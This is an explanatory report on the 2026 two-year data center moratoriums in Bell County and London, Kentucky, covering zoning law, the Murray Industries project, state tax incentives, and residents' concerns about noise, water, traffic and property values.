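# The two-year data center moratoriums in London and Bell County, Kentucky, in 2026

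## The two votes, and how Kentucky governs data centers

In the summer of 2026, two local governments in southeastern Kentucky halted new data centers for two years. The Bell County Fiscal Court, which is the county's elected governing body and not a court of law, gave final approval to its ban on July 2. The city council of London, the seat of nearby Laurel County, passed its own ban on August 3. Both bans are moratoriums, which means they end on a set date unless officials extend them. A data center is a building full of computer servers that store and process data. Developers had begun to propose far larger ones than most of those already running in the state.

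The London council approved its moratorium on the night of Monday, August 3. LEX 18, a Lexington television station, reported the Monday vote, and Z93 Country's *London City Council passes 2-year data center moratorium* (2026) appeared the next day. Bell County's fiscal court voted in July, but the vote is often dated to August, probably because of a radio story. Ramlagan's (2026) *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium* appeared on August 12 with a present-tense headline and no date for the vote. Niemeyer (2026), in *Bell County passed a data center moratorium. Residents worry that work continues*, had already written on August 4 that the court acted "last month", and Burris (2026), in *Despite online chatter, Knox County officials say there are no data center*, also puts the vote in July. The county can also be confused with Bell County, Texas, where officials debated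 their own moratorium in the same months.

### Bell County and London

Bell County is in the southeastern corner of Kentucky, bordering Virginia and Tennessee. Its seat is Pineville and its largest city is Middlesboro. The U.S. Census Bureau put the population at 22,829 in July 2025, about 5 percent lower than in 2020 and a fifth lower than in 2010. In 1950, when coal mining was the region's main source of work, the county had 47,602 people, more than twice as many as now. Machines and then mine closures eliminated most of those jobs.

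Many of those who remain are poor. Median household income from 2020 to 2024 was $31,354, nearly a third of residents live in poverty, and only 42 percent of people aged 16 and over have a civilian job or are looking for one. Employers in the whole county had 6,692 people on their payrolls in 2023. A promise of jobs matters a good deal there, and Dale Murray, whose company Murray Industries wants to build a data center in the area, argued that the project would bring them. Mining also left behind electrical equipment that developers want. Niemeyer reported that the land Murray is considering, along the line between Bell and Knox counties, still has some from the coal years.

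London is a small county seat on Interstate 75, the main highway south from Lexington into Tennessee. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *London, Kentucky* lists a mayor, a council and a population of 7,578 in 2022. USAFacts, which republishes government statistics, puts the city's population at about 7,600 in 2024 and Laurel County's at about 63,700 in 2025. America by Numbers' *London, Kentucky*, which draws on the same Census Bureau survey, puts the city's median income at $47,591, roughly 50% above Bell County's, and the typical home at $170,200, compared with $89,000 in Bell County.

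### Large and small data centers

Servers run day and night, so data centers are usually measured by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW). A 100 MW facility uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes, according to *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a guide for local officials from the state's Energy Planning and Inventory Commission (EPIC). Bell County has just under 10,000 households, so one such facility would use about eight times as much electricity as all the county's homes.

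Kentucky has had data centers for a long time, but mostly small ones for services such as online storage. Kentucky Lantern's *See where data center developers are looking to build in Kentucky*, a map and project list from a nonprofit news outlet, puts their usual capacity at 1 to 5 MW. At EPIC's rate, that would power 800 to 4,000 homes. The boom in artificial intelligence has multiplied hyperscale data centers, which can draw 100 MW or more, and some of the Kentucky proposals would use far more than that. The one in Mason County would use 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW), nearly as much as the county's coal-fired power station can produce at most, roughly 1,300 MW. In October, the county's judge-executive (the elected head of a county government) revealed that the project belongs to the technology company Meta.

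EPIC says Kentucky attracts data centers because it has low electricity rates, available land, water for cooling, a growing fiber-optic network, and a tax incentive program that the legislature created in 2024. Niemeyer also points to a preference for idle industrial sites, since a shuttered mine or mill may already have the heavy power connection that a data center needs. The Lantern's list supports this. It includes the coal land in Bell County, an idled aluminum mill in Hancock County, a former steel mill in Greenup County, and a former uranium enrichment plant in McCracken County.

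By Burris's figures, Kentucky had 18 planned data centers and four in operation on August 17. The Lantern's October 22 list has the same totals, but it counts one project by the company TeraWulf twice, under Boyd and Greenup counties, so there are 17 planned projects. Not all of them are hyperscale by the 100 MW standard. One in Pikeville, for example, would draw 25 to 30 MW. The planned projects are also at different stages. The metro council has already approved one in Louisville, while the fiscal court in Carroll County had agreed to send a letter starting the process for state tax breaks for another.

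The Lantern counts four data centers in operation, while a caption that WUKY (2026), the Lexington public radio station, ran with Ramlagan's story cites a Kentucky Association of Counties count of more than two dozen. Both counts can be right because the Lantern leaves out small facilities. All four on its list were built to mine Bitcoin, and one of them, in Wolfe County, was reportedly shutting down in July.

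These totals do not forecast what developers will build. EPIC says that one Kentucky utility had nearly 30 potential projects under consideration in early 2026, but it cautions officials that developers routinely send inquiries to several states at once while they decide where to go. A county may therefore get a lot of attention from a company that never builds there. According to EPIC, the signs of a serious project are that the developer has paid the utility for engineering studies, controls the land, has started on local permits and has a signed service agreement.

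### Who decides

Kentucky has no statewide rules on where a data center may go. Ashley Wilmes, who directs the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, told Ramlagan that the state does not regulate data centers as a category. She said local governments are working out for themselves how to classify buildings that are part warehouse, part computer and often part power plant.

At the state level, the legislature sets the tax breaks, and the Public Service Commission regulates utilities and approves the rates that customers pay. On August 6, three days after London's vote, Governor Andy Beshear issued an executive order that, according to Burris, curbs state permits for data centers unless the companies can minimize the effects on utility customers. Such an order can slow a project or make it more expensive, but the county or the city still decides whether a particular site in Bell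 County is suitable for a data center.

A county government generally makes land-use rules for unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city, and a city makes them within its own limits. When Bullitt County, south of Louisville, considered a 12-month moratorium, WDRB (2026) reported that it would apply only to unincorporated land, though the county's cities could adopt it as well. London's ban applies only within the city limits, as Z93 Country noted, and about seven in eight Laurel County residents live outside them.

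Annexation can also take land out of a county moratorium's reach. Sonka (2026), in *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium*, reported that Mercer County's fiscal court had passed a one-year moratorium while the small city of Burgin was weighing a plan to annex county land for a data center. Burgin residents packed a council meeting to object, and the council put off its vote. The Secretary of State's filings show that London, too, annexed about 640 acres in recent years, most of it a corridor along Interstate 75 and two other roads, and later gave all of it up.

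Local officials can also ban data centers permanently. In September 2026, Woodford County, in the horse-farm country west of Lexington, became the first in Kentucky to do so, according to *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (Niemeyer, 2026). Its leaders wanted to protect farmland. Bell County and London were more cautious and left open whether to allow data centers in the long term.

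### Two readings

Officials normally have to present a Kentucky ordinance at two separate meetings, called readings, and they take the final vote at the second. July 2 and August 3 are therefore the dates that matter, and any earlier mention of either ban in a meeting record would refer to a proposal.

The City of London, Kentucky's *Official Acts & Records Directory* shows how this works in practice. The council read an ordinance on its own meeting times on March 2, 2026, read it again on March 9 and published it on March 18. The gap between readings is often about a month, though in January 2026 the council read a budget amendment twice in two days. Some proposals never come to a vote. In 2002 the council gave an ordinance naming a street Sled Lane a first reading but never a second, and the directory lists it as rejected. Emergencies are the exception to the two readings. In January 2026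 the city published an emergency budget ordinance with only one reading on record.

The form of a moratorium also affects whether it can be enforced. The *London, Kentucky Code of Ordinances* (2020) defines an ordinance as a regulation "of a general and permanent nature" that is enforceable as local law, and a resolution as a less formal expression of the council's opinion, will or policy, suited to special or temporary business. Under those definitions, a moratorium needs to be an ordinance to have the force of local law, even though a two-year pause might seem temporary. On August 3, the London council used an ordinance for the data center moratorium and a resolution to authorize an ambulance agreement.

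### Counties with zoning and counties without

What a moratorium stops depends on whether the place has zoning, the local rules on which uses are allowed on which land. Kentucky law authorizes every city and county to adopt zoning, according to the American Planning Association's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, but only a third of counties have done so, according to the Kentucky Association of Counties' *Planning and zoning 101 for counties*.

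A government that wants zoning must first form a planning unit, either alone, jointly between a county and its cities, or with neighboring counties, according to Justia's *100.113 Types of planning units permitted* (2025). The zoning text must then list the types of zones and the rules for each, which must be uniform throughout the zone. FindLaw's copy of the law also requires the text to provide for exceptions, including conditional use permits, which officials grant only after a hearing and on set conditions.

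In a zoned county, a developer must find a zone that allows a data center or apply for a zone change or a conditional use permit. Officials can attach conditions or refuse at each of these steps, and a moratorium can freeze the applications. But many zoning codes were written before hyperscale data centers existed, which weakens these controls. Wilmes told Ramlagan that in Simpson County, a proposed data center with its own power plant fell under "service establishment", a category meant for laundromats and hair salons. Her organization has written a model ordinance that gives data centers their own category and requires a conditional use permit.

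Local governments disagree on what the new rules should measure. Louisville's draft ordinance would ban data centers of more than 500,000 square feet and require a conditional use permit for smaller ones. Wilmes objects that floor area is the wrong test. She seems to be right, since noise and power use depend on what is running inside a building, and a small one can affect its neighbors more than a large one. Lexington is writing its rules by zone. According to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*, the council voted in October 2026 to advance a measure removing data processing centers from the principal uses allowed in several zones, and sent the planning commission a separate proposal for a special data center zone. It also extended its moratorium until at least October 2027 while the rules are being written.

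In a county without zoning, a landowner needs no zone change or conditional use permit, so the county has no land-use application to freeze. If the fiscal court wants to stop a data center, it has to prohibit the construction itself.

London has zoning. The City of London, Kentucky's *Planning & Zoning* describes a planning commission that reviews development plans and enforces the zoning code, and a board of adjustment that meets monthly. Applying for a zone change costs $500, and applying for a conditional use permit costs $200. In a recent case, the commission held hearings in August and October 2025 on rezoning a Chestnut Place LLC property from residential to commercial, and the council then read the rezoning ordinance twice in December. A draft of a new zoning ordinance from the City of London, Kentucky (2025) keeps decisions about the zoning map with the city. London's council can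 therefore write permanent data center rules into its existing code before the moratorium runs out.

It is unclear whether Bell County has zoning. Based on the Association of Counties' figure, any given Kentucky county is more likely than not to have none. The Census Bureau counted 41 building permits in Bell County in 2025, but those permits do not show that the county has rules about where houses may go. The best clue is how the county attorney, Chris Douglas, explained the moratorium to Niemeyer in August. He said that workers making improvements on the site for a data center would break the ban, and he did not mention a zone or a withheld permit. One would expect an official in a county without zoning to describe it this way, though a county with zoning could also ban construction outright.

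## What developers had proposed in Bell County and London

### The Murray Industries project

The site Douglas was talking about belongs to Murray Industries, a Lexington company owned by Dale Murray. It lies near the Knox County line, and the online petition *Keep Industrial Data Centers Away from Bell County Homes* places it on Bell Jellico Mine Road near Highway 92, close to established homes. Murray wants to build a hyperscale data center there. He reportedly said Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E and KU), the sister companies that form the state's largest electric utility, had 360 MW to spare nearby.

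The location also worried people in neighboring Knox County. Burris reported that residents there planned to speak against data centers at a fiscal court meeting on August 26, although the court's clerk, Amy McAdams, wrote that the county was not aware of any coming. Her statement suggests that the building would be on the Bell County side of the line, where the moratorium applies.

The project had moved beyond discussion when the fiscal court voted. Niemeyer reported that a large area of the site was already clear of trees and brush. On July 31, LG&E and KU told state regulators that substation construction had begun at a 360 MW "Pineville project", though a spokesperson would not confirm that this was Murray's project. If it was, the proposal met at least two of EPIC's signs of a serious project, because the developer owned the land and the utility had finished its engineering studies.

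The project had no publicly named customer. Murray Industries would supply the site, and another company would presumably fill it with servers. The utility's filing mentions "detailed discussions with the potential end user" but does not name the company. Such secrecy is common in Kentucky. Forward Kentucky's *The AI data center boom is coming for Kentucky* describes proposals in Oldham, Simpson, Meade and Mason counties whose developers would not identify the technology company involved, which made residents trust the developers' promises less. In Mason County, Meta's role stayed secret for more than a year.

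The unnamed end user would decide how many people work in the building, how it is cooled and how often the equipment is replaced. Without a signed tenant, Murray may not have been able to give firm numbers, and any permanent jobs he promised would have been at another company.

### Why developers want old coal land

A data center earns nothing until it has power, and getting power to an empty field can take years of studies, land purchases and construction. Using what is left of a mine's power supply can save some of that time. According to WEKU's *KY General Assembly could revisit tax breaks for data centers* (2026), State Senator Robby Mills, a Republican from Henderson, told EPIC in August that developers now want "speed to market", which may be worth more to them than a tax break.

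Leftover mining equipment probably provides only part of the electrical connection a developer needs. If the Pineville project is Murray's, the utility still had to build a substation there.

Industrial land can also be easier to defend in public than farmland. Louisville Public Media's *‘Hyperscale’ data center project drawing resistance in rural Oldham County* (2025) described a developer's plan for a 2-million-square-foot, 600 MW data center on farmland near Louisville. After residents objected, the company shrank the plan and moved it to another site. Murray could say that his land had already been used for industry. The Bell County petition disputes this, describing the area as traditionally residential, agricultural and recreational. Both descriptions can be accurate, since people still live near mines that have closed.

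### Murray's case for the project

Murray told a crowd in Pineville in late June that the investment could reach billions of dollars. He warned that if the project went elsewhere, Bell County would lose the jobs and the tax money. This account comes from *Bell County has seen this movie before* (Knuckles, 2026), a commentary by a writer who grew up in the county and is wary of the project.

The argument is strong in a county that has lost so many people and jobs. New investments there are usually small. In April 2025, for example, the governor's office announced a $2.1 million sawmill with 37 new jobs, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development's *E & E Hardwoods To Establish New Operation in Bell County* (2025). A $2 billion data center would be about 950 times as large an investment, on land that has little other use now that the coal business has gone.

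Knuckles accepts much of this. He calls the economic case "real" and says a large project could widen the tax base, help pay for schools and roads, and bring construction work. Since the state has already decided to offer tax breaks for data centers, he also sees a fair argument that Bell County should get a share of the business. Other coal communities have reached the same conclusion. Tate (2026), in *Western Kentucky welcomes data centers*, found people at the other end of the state who hoped data centers would replace the money they lost with coal.

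The warning that the project could leave is harder to judge. Murray's tenant can choose another site, and developers do compare locations. The organizers of a large Louisville project told WDRB that the state's tax breaks had played a role in their choice of site. A company in a hurry is unlikely to wait out Bell County's two-year moratorium.

But the same hurry gives the county bargaining power. Developers are short of power, so if 360 MW really is available near the site, another company might want it in 2028. The county could lose this tenant and still keep most of what attracted it, unless the utility commits the electricity to someone else in the meantime. Murray was probably right that the county could lose this deal because of a moratorium, but he had less reason to imply that there would never be another.

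### How many jobs

A data center needs far more people to build it than to run it. Knuckles cites a proposed Kentucky campus whose developer projected thousands of construction workers but only about 175 permanent jobs on site. Neither he nor Niemeyer gives a job figure for the Murray project, so the other campus's figures are at best a rough guide to it.

The 175 jobs would still matter in Bell County, where they would increase payroll employment by about 2.6 percent. That is nearly five times the number of jobs at the new sawmill, but fewer than at the large employers older residents remember. The Middlesboro tannery, which later became notorious for polluting Yellow Creek, had 363 production and administrative workers in 1981, about twice as many.

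The size of the investment is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because most of the money goes into equipment. The sawmill cost about $57,000 per job. A $2 billion data center with 175 workers would cost about $11 million per job, or 200 times as much. Residents who heard "billions" and expected jobs on the scale of the coal industry would be disappointed, but the high cost per job would not make it a bad project for the county, which would not be paying for the building.

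The construction jobs would be more numerous but temporary. Bell County's small workforce could hardly supply thousands of builders, so many would have to come from elsewhere. They would rent rooms and buy meals for a few years and then leave.

State law does little to ensure that the permanent jobs appear. An earlier bill would have required a data center in a county of under 100,000 people to create and keep at least 20 jobs in return for its tax break, Data Center Dynamics reported. The current law defines a qualifying project by how much the company invests, with no minimum number of jobs. EPIC therefore advises local officials to get the number of permanent jobs written into a development agreement, and Knuckles wants Bell County to do the same.

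### The state sales tax exemption

In 2024 the Kentucky legislature exempted large data centers in Louisville from sales tax on their equipment. In 2025 it extended the exemption to the rest of the state, in a bill that Governor Beshear let become law without his signature, according to WDRB. A project in Bell County could not have qualified before the change took effect on June 27, 2025.

Companies can qualify for Kentucky's data center tax incentives with a smaller investment in less populous counties. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 154.20-220 to 154.20-229* requires $450 million in a county of 100,000 people or more, $100 million in one of between 50,000 and 100,000, and $25 million in one of 50,000 or fewer. The minimum is $25 million in Bell County and, according to the law firm Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Vastly Expands Data Center Tax Incentives*, $100 million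 in Laurel County. A hyperscale project costing billions would meet any of these minimums.

The law has a separate category for a "project organizer", a company that only prepares a site with power, water and security for someone else to use. A project organizer must invest at least $150 million, wherever the site is. Murray Industries might fall into this category if it leaves the data center itself to a tenant, and the tenant could then seek its own exemption.

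The Kentucky General Assembly's *Exemption for certain data center equipment* and the definitions together set out how the break works:

1. The company asks the Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority, a state body, for approval. If the authority agrees, the two sign a memorandum of agreement, which counts as preliminary approval.
2. The state Department of Revenue issues a certificate of exemption. The company or its contractor gives this to sellers and pays no sales tax on the equipment.
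3. By September 1 each year, the company reports what it bought and how much tax it did not pay, with certification from an independent party. These figures are not confidential.
4. The company has five years from preliminary approval to invest the required minimum. The authority then verifies the investment and gives final approval.
5. If the authority terminates the exemption, the Department of Revenue bills the company for the unpaid tax with interest.

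The company gets the exemption before it has to prove its investment. A project organizer can keep the exemption for up to 15 years. Other companies can keep it for up to 25 years, or 50 if they invest at least $450 million. A multibillion-dollar data center approved in Bell County in 2028 could therefore buy equipment tax-free until 2078.

The exemption covers nearly all of the data center's equipment and software, including servers, cooling systems, substations, batteries and backup generators. It also covers replacements and upgrades, which add up over 50 years because operators replace servers every few years. The company still pays sales tax on electricity, office equipment and building materials, and it cannot combine the exemption with the state's other economic development incentives.

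Kentucky's sales tax is 6 percent, so the state gives up $60 million on every $1 billion of exempt equipment. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, estimated that four planned projects could cost the state $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and more each time the companies replaced their equipment, WEKU reported. The state had not yet lost any of this revenue by August 2026, because no data center had applied for the exemption. But early estimates of such costs have often been too low. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Texas expected in 2023 that its own exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025, then raised the estimate to more than $1 billion two years later.

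Lawmakers have begun to doubt the tax breaks. Mills suggested limiting them to 10 years instead of 50. Beshear went further and called for ending them (Sonka, *Kentucky Gov. Andy Beshear calls for ending state tax incentives*, August 27, 2026). By November, the president of the state Senate was open to reviewing the exemption but not to repealing it (James, *Kentucky's data center tax incentives might get a second look*, 2026). The next legislative session begins on January 5, 2027, so the terms may well change before Bell County's moratorium ends.

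### What the county and its schools would get

Kentucky counties don't levy a sales tax, so the exemption mainly costs the state. Representative Tommy Truett, a Republican who supported the exemption at first, explained the reasoning in a video that WUKY (2026) quoted. He said a company that came to Jackson County, which borders Laurel County, would still pay property and utility taxes and would avoid only "a sales tax on the guts of the inside of the building."

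The property tax could be large because the equipment is expensive. NetChoice's *Hyperscale Data Centers Could Deliver Hundreds of Millions in Tax Revenue* (2026), which summarizes a study prepared for that technology trade group, says that Kentucky taxes equipment at 45 cents per $100 of value, about four times the rate on real estate. On $1 billion of equipment, the tax would be $4.5 million a year. These appear to be the state's own rates, though, and Bell County's revenue would depend on the rates that the county and its school districts set.

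NetChoice also makes the fair point that operators keep renewing the tax base by replacing old hardware, since servers lose value quickly and would otherwise bring in less tax each year. Each replacement would also be exempt from sales tax, so the purchases that maintain local revenue would add to the state's loss.

Almost all Kentucky school districts also receive a tax on electricity sales, usually 3 percent, according to *Some KY schools and local governments eye a data center tax windfall* (Niemeyer, 2026). At that rate, local schools would get $3 million for every $100 million that a data center spent on power.

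Niemeyer's and Knuckles's accounts include no revenue estimate for the Murray project. The nearest comparison is in Hancock County, where the developer TeraWulf estimates that its 482 MW data center would bring in more than $22 million in local taxes in its first year. At the same rate per megawatt, a 360 MW project would bring in about $16 million, or about $700 for each Bell County resident. This is only a rough guide, because TeraWulf's figure is a developer's estimate for a county with different tax rates.

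Some of this money may never arrive. Kentucky exempts manufacturers' machinery from local property taxes and their energy from the school utility tax. Mark Sommer, a Louisville tax attorney who has represented a data center company, argues that data centers should qualify too, because they "process" data and make a digital product. Jason Bailey, who directs the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, thinks a court could accept this argument after a county has approved a project, which would eliminate most of the local benefit. An association of school superintendents wants the legislature to settle the question.

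Bailey and a colleague, Pam Thomas, also point to industrial revenue bonds. A county can use these to buy a developer's property and lease it back, which eliminates the property tax because the government then owns the property. Bailey doubts that many local officials would agree to this while data centers are so unpopular. Bell County's fiscal court could refuse to issue such bonds, but it has no such control over the manufacturing exemption, which is the greater danger to its revenue.

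Beshear's August order directs developers to pay their "fair share" of state and local taxes, and TeraWulf has pledged to do so. A county relying on that money would be safer with a contract. EPIC tells officials to ask for specific property tax figures and put them in the development agreement.

### No known proposal in London

No data center project has been publicly reported in London. The Kentucky Lantern's list, updated on October 22, has no entry for London or anywhere else in Laurel County. The list does not seem to leave out small projects, since it includes a 15 MW site in Christian County. LEX 18 and Z93 Country also mentioned no developer when they covered the council's vote.

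The council's stated reason also suggests that it was acting in advance of any particular project. City leaders told LEX 18 that they wanted time to study how data centers had affected infrastructure and local resources elsewhere in Kentucky and the country. If they had been responding to a specific proposal, they would more likely have talked about its site or its demand for power.

There is no evidence that a developer had approached the city, though a private inquiry is still possible, since by EPIC's count one utility alone was considering more potential projects than the Lantern lists for the whole state. Other local governments have acted without being approached. *Rowan County approves two-year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects* (Barber, 2026) reported in September that the northeastern Kentucky county had passed its own two-year moratorium, although officials said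 no company had contacted them. The western Kentucky city of Murray, which has no connection to Dale Murray's company, was writing data center zoning rules although it had no proposal, according to States Newsroom. Cave City, by contrast, passed its moratorium after a developer approached local leaders.

By acting early, London avoided the argument that Bell County had over land already cleared and jobs promised, but its council also had less to study. Bell County can ask Murray how many people would work at his site and what taxes it would pay, while London has to estimate the effects of a data center without knowing its size, location or owner.

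## Residents' objections on noise, water, traffic and land

Opponents of the Murray project set out their objections in the online petition *Keep Industrial Data Centers Away from Bell County Homes*. It lists as decision-makers Judge-Executive Albey Brock and several magistrates, who sit with him on the fiscal court. The petition has 1,290 signatures, equal to nearly 6 percent of the county's population, though people who live elsewhere can also sign.

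The signers objected to round-the-clock noise, traffic, possible harm to streams, industry in a rural area, lower property values and too little local review. They asked officials to reject the project or at least require environmental, noise and traffic studies and public hearings before granting any permit. They did not ask for a moratorium, although they noted in the petition that other Kentucky communities were considering one.

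The petition's complaints about the site don't mention electricity bills. Ted Smith, an environmental health researcher at the University of Louisville, suggested a reason on *Data Centers*, a panel discussion that KET, Kentucky's public television network, broadcast in summer 2026. He said higher power prices would affect a much larger area than the community around a data center, so they can't fully explain why that community is upset. Noise and trucks mostly affect people who live nearby.

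In late June, hundreds of people packed the old courthouse in Pineville to argue about the project, according to Knuckles. At the meeting, where Murray talked about billions of dollars, residents asked him about water, noise, roads and power use. One argued that whatever affected a single family, or the mountains, would affect everyone. Crews had already begun clearing land near some of their homes, and neighbors later said the moratorium had given them their first quiet in weeks.

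WUKY's story credits residents' activism for the ban, and the timing supports this, since the fiscal court voted within days of the meeting.

Some of the anger was about how developers and officials behaved. In Boyd and Greenup counties, where TeraWulf wants to build, a resident told KET that local officials "made decisions without us." State Representative Adam Moore, a Lexington Democrat, said on the same program that a company may have good reason to hide how it arranges its servers, but not how much land and water it needs or how much noise and heat it will produce. Bell County residents needed that information to judge the Murray project.

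### Noise

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat make most of the noise. Fans run day and night. Many buildings also have chillers, which work like large refrigerators and have compressors that hum. Backup generators are louder, but they normally run only during power failures and tests.

Wolfe County, also in eastern Kentucky, has an operating data center. In LEX News' *Wolfe County resident frustrated by ongoing industrial hum of data center*, Barbara Campbell, who has lived on the same road there for more than 40 years, said that Artemis Power Tech set up next to her home in fall 2023 without notice. She has heard its cooling fans ever since. After reporters began asking about complaints, the company hung a tarp over the metal fence, but this did not solve the problem for her. A tarp is too light to block much sound, especially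 low-pitched sound.

Campbell's experience suggests that noise could be a problem in Bell County, but it doesn't reliably predict how loud a data center there would be. A 360 MW data center would have to remove far more heat than Kentucky's small Bitcoin mines, but it would also have a far larger budget for quiet fans and solid walls. LEX News gave no decibel readings, so the noise at Campbell's house can't be compared with the limits that other places have set.

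Those limits do not always satisfy the neighbors. In Ohio, township trustees received complaints about an "industrial buzz" from data centers that may have complied with the local noise rule, WYSU (2025) reported. The way officials measure sound could explain this. Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. But low-pitched sound carries farther and passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, so a hum can keep someone awake even when the dBA reading is low.

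Noise limits can also be too high. The city of Sanford, outside Kentucky, limits data centers to 65 dBA at the edge of their property and allows independent testing, according to States Newsroom. Residents there called this too weak, and they have a good argument. The limit is louder than ordinary conversation, which is about 60 dBA, and data center noise is constant. In 1974 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) identified an outdoor average of 55 decibels as the level that would protect people from annoyance, using a scale that adds 10 decibels to any noise at night. On that scale, a constant 65 dBA is about 71 decibels. A data center running constantly would have to stay below about 49 dBA to meet the EPA's level.

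Distance reduces the noise only gradually. Sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a fan that measures 65 dBA at 200 feet would still measure about 53 dBA at 800 feet. Noise from a long bank of fans fades more slowly. In the mountains, a ridge may shield one house from the noise while a valley wall reflects it toward another.

No one knows whether such noise makes people ill. Smith told KET that there are no epidemiological studies (comparisons of illness among people with different exposures) of people living near data centers. Research on long-term exposure to very low sound is also thin. He still took the complaints seriously, particularly those from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers close together.

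The backup generators would emit diesel exhaust, which researchers have studied for decades. Smith linked it to cancers and cardiovascular disease. Backing up all 360 MW with 3 MW diesel generators, a common size for large data centers, would take 120 of them. They would do little harm if they ran for a few hours a month, but considerably more if the operator used them whenever the grid was short of power.

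Developers can reduce the noise by choosing larger, slower fans, enclosing the equipment and putting it on the side away from homes. Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, said the group's model rules require a noise study before construction and measurements once the data center is running. They also require the cleanest possible backup generation and encourage batteries in place of diesel. The group has written one version for counties with planning and zoning and another for "home rule" counties, which would act under their general powers. Bell County could use the second version even if it has no zoning.

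### Water

How much water a data center uses depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporative cooling uses little electricity but a lot of water. Warm water from the building flows through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away.

Evaporating one liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If a data center used 360 MW around the clock and relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, it would evaporate about 3.4 million gallons a day. An American household uses roughly 300 gallons a day, so the data center would need more water than all of Bell County's households combined. A real one would probably use less, because its servers would not always run at full power and cold weather would do some of the cooling.

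That demand would be hard to meet locally. Gary told KET that many water systems in eastern Kentucky already struggle to supply enough clean drinking water.

Evaporative cooling also produces wastewater. Minerals stay behind when water evaporates, so operators have to drain some of the remaining water and add fresh water. They also add chemicals to prevent scale, corrosion and bacteria. The drained water usually goes to a sewage plant, while fine droplets can drift out of the cooling tower into the air. The Kentucky Resources Council's model ordinance covers these droplets as well as water consumption, according to WUKY.

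The main alternative is closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes and releases its heat to the outside air using something like a car radiator. The operator fills the system once and tops it up occasionally. Gary's group would require closed-loop systems, and TeraWulf has promised one for its project in Boyd and Greenup counties.

Closed-loop cooling can need more electricity than evaporative cooling. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the air, but a radiator can't, so on hot days the operator may have to run chillers. How much more electricity this takes depends on the weather and how warm the servers can safely get. For a 360 MW data center, each additional 1 percent would be 3.6 MW, or about as much as 2,900 homes use at EPIC's rate. If the utility can deliver only 360 MW, running chillers would leave less power for the servers that bring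 in revenue, giving the operator a financial reason to prefer evaporation.

Using radiators to save water can also make a data center louder, because they need many fans to move enough air. Bell County would have to set its noise and water rules together, or a developer could satisfy one group of neighbors by making things worse for another.

The term "closed-loop" can mislead people too. Some data centers have a sealed loop indoors that passes its heat to an evaporative tower outdoors. The developer can truthfully call this closed-loop cooling even though the tower uses a lot of water. A limit on gallons per day would be harder to get around than a rule that names a type of cooling. Knuckles calls closed-loop cooling "a design choice, not a guarantee" and asks for water use to be part of a binding agreement.

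Mud may be the more immediate danger to the streams near the site. Rain washes soil off bare slopes, and a large area had already been cleared before the county acted. Builders normally control this runoff with silt fences, settling ponds and quick replanting. Stopping construction does not restore plant cover, so the county has reason to check what happens to the cleared land while the project is on hold.

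### Trucks on Highway 92

The petitioners expected dangerous traffic on Highway 92 and Bell Jellico Mine Road during construction and after the data center opened. Their case is much stronger for construction, when builders would have to bring in gravel, concrete, steel and transformers, and thousands of workers might drive to the site. If 2,000 workers came in separate cars, they would make 4,000 trips a day. A permanent staff of 175, the figure from the other Kentucky campus that Knuckles cites, would make about 350.

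Trucks also wear out roads much faster than cars. A common engineering rule of thumb is that damage rises with the fourth power of the weight on each axle. An axle carrying 18,000 pounds therefore does about as much damage as 6,500 car axles carrying 2,000 pounds each. Rural roads often have thinner pavement than major highways, and repairs can become necessary after the builders have left.

The traffic problems are easier to solve than the noise. A county can ask for fixed truck routes, a ban on deliveries when school buses are running, and a bond, money the developer loses if it doesn't repair the road. Highway 92 is a state road, so the state would have to agree to any work there. The traffic study the petitioners wanted would show which curves and junctions need work. It would be most useful before the heavy trucks arrive, but developers have little reason to pay for one unless officials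 insist.

### Homes and property values

The worry about property values is reasonable but hard to prove. Campbell believes the hum in Wolfe County has made her home less valuable, since it is the first thing visitors mention. LEX News reported that county assessments there have not changed. This is weak evidence against her, because assessments are officials' estimates rather than sale prices, and tax records don't show when the sound of the fans puts off a buyer.

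WNKY's *Simpson County residents express concerns over proposed data center* reported that some homeowners near the proposed three-building project were selling what they had expected to be their "forever home" before construction had started. Their decision to sell shows how strongly they disliked the plan, but not how it affected prices. A developer may pay well for land it needs, but an owner just outside the site gets the noise without an offer.

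The typical home in Bell County is worth $89,000, so a 10 percent drop in value would cost its owner $8,900, more than a quarter of the median household's annual income. Nobody knows whether a drop of that size is likely. The effect would depend on how much of a data center a buyer could see and hear from the house.

Local governments usually try to protect homes with a setback, or minimum distance. A proposal in Mercer County would keep data centers at least 750 feet from residential areas and allow them on only 1,500 acres, the Harrodsburg Herald reported. Graddy, a lawyer for the opposition group We Are Mercer County, still asked the planning commission to delete the whole section. He accused the commission of trying "to zone without planning."

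Louisville Public Media (2025) reported that the original plan for a 600 MW data center in Oldham County put a building about 850 feet from one family's home. That is farther than Mercer County's proposed minimum, but local resistance still made the developer move. A setback chosen without a noise study may be far too short for a large bank of fans, or longer than necessary for a quiet building behind a ridge.

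Flat land is also scarce in the mountains of Bell County, so homes and large buildings compete for the same valley floors and benches, and a generous setback could rule out a site altogether. Niemeyer reported that the family of Emily Diaz, a leading critic of the project, lives right next to the land. Changes to the fans would not give her family back the rural surroundings the petition describes.

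Smith told KET he was surprised that many companies choosing sites had not considered the people nearby at all. He wondered whether Kentucky could learn something from putting data centers in its abandoned coal mines, though he admitted this might be too optimistic. The Murray site shows the limits of the idea, because it has the coal history he had in mind but people still live nearby.

### Yellow Creek

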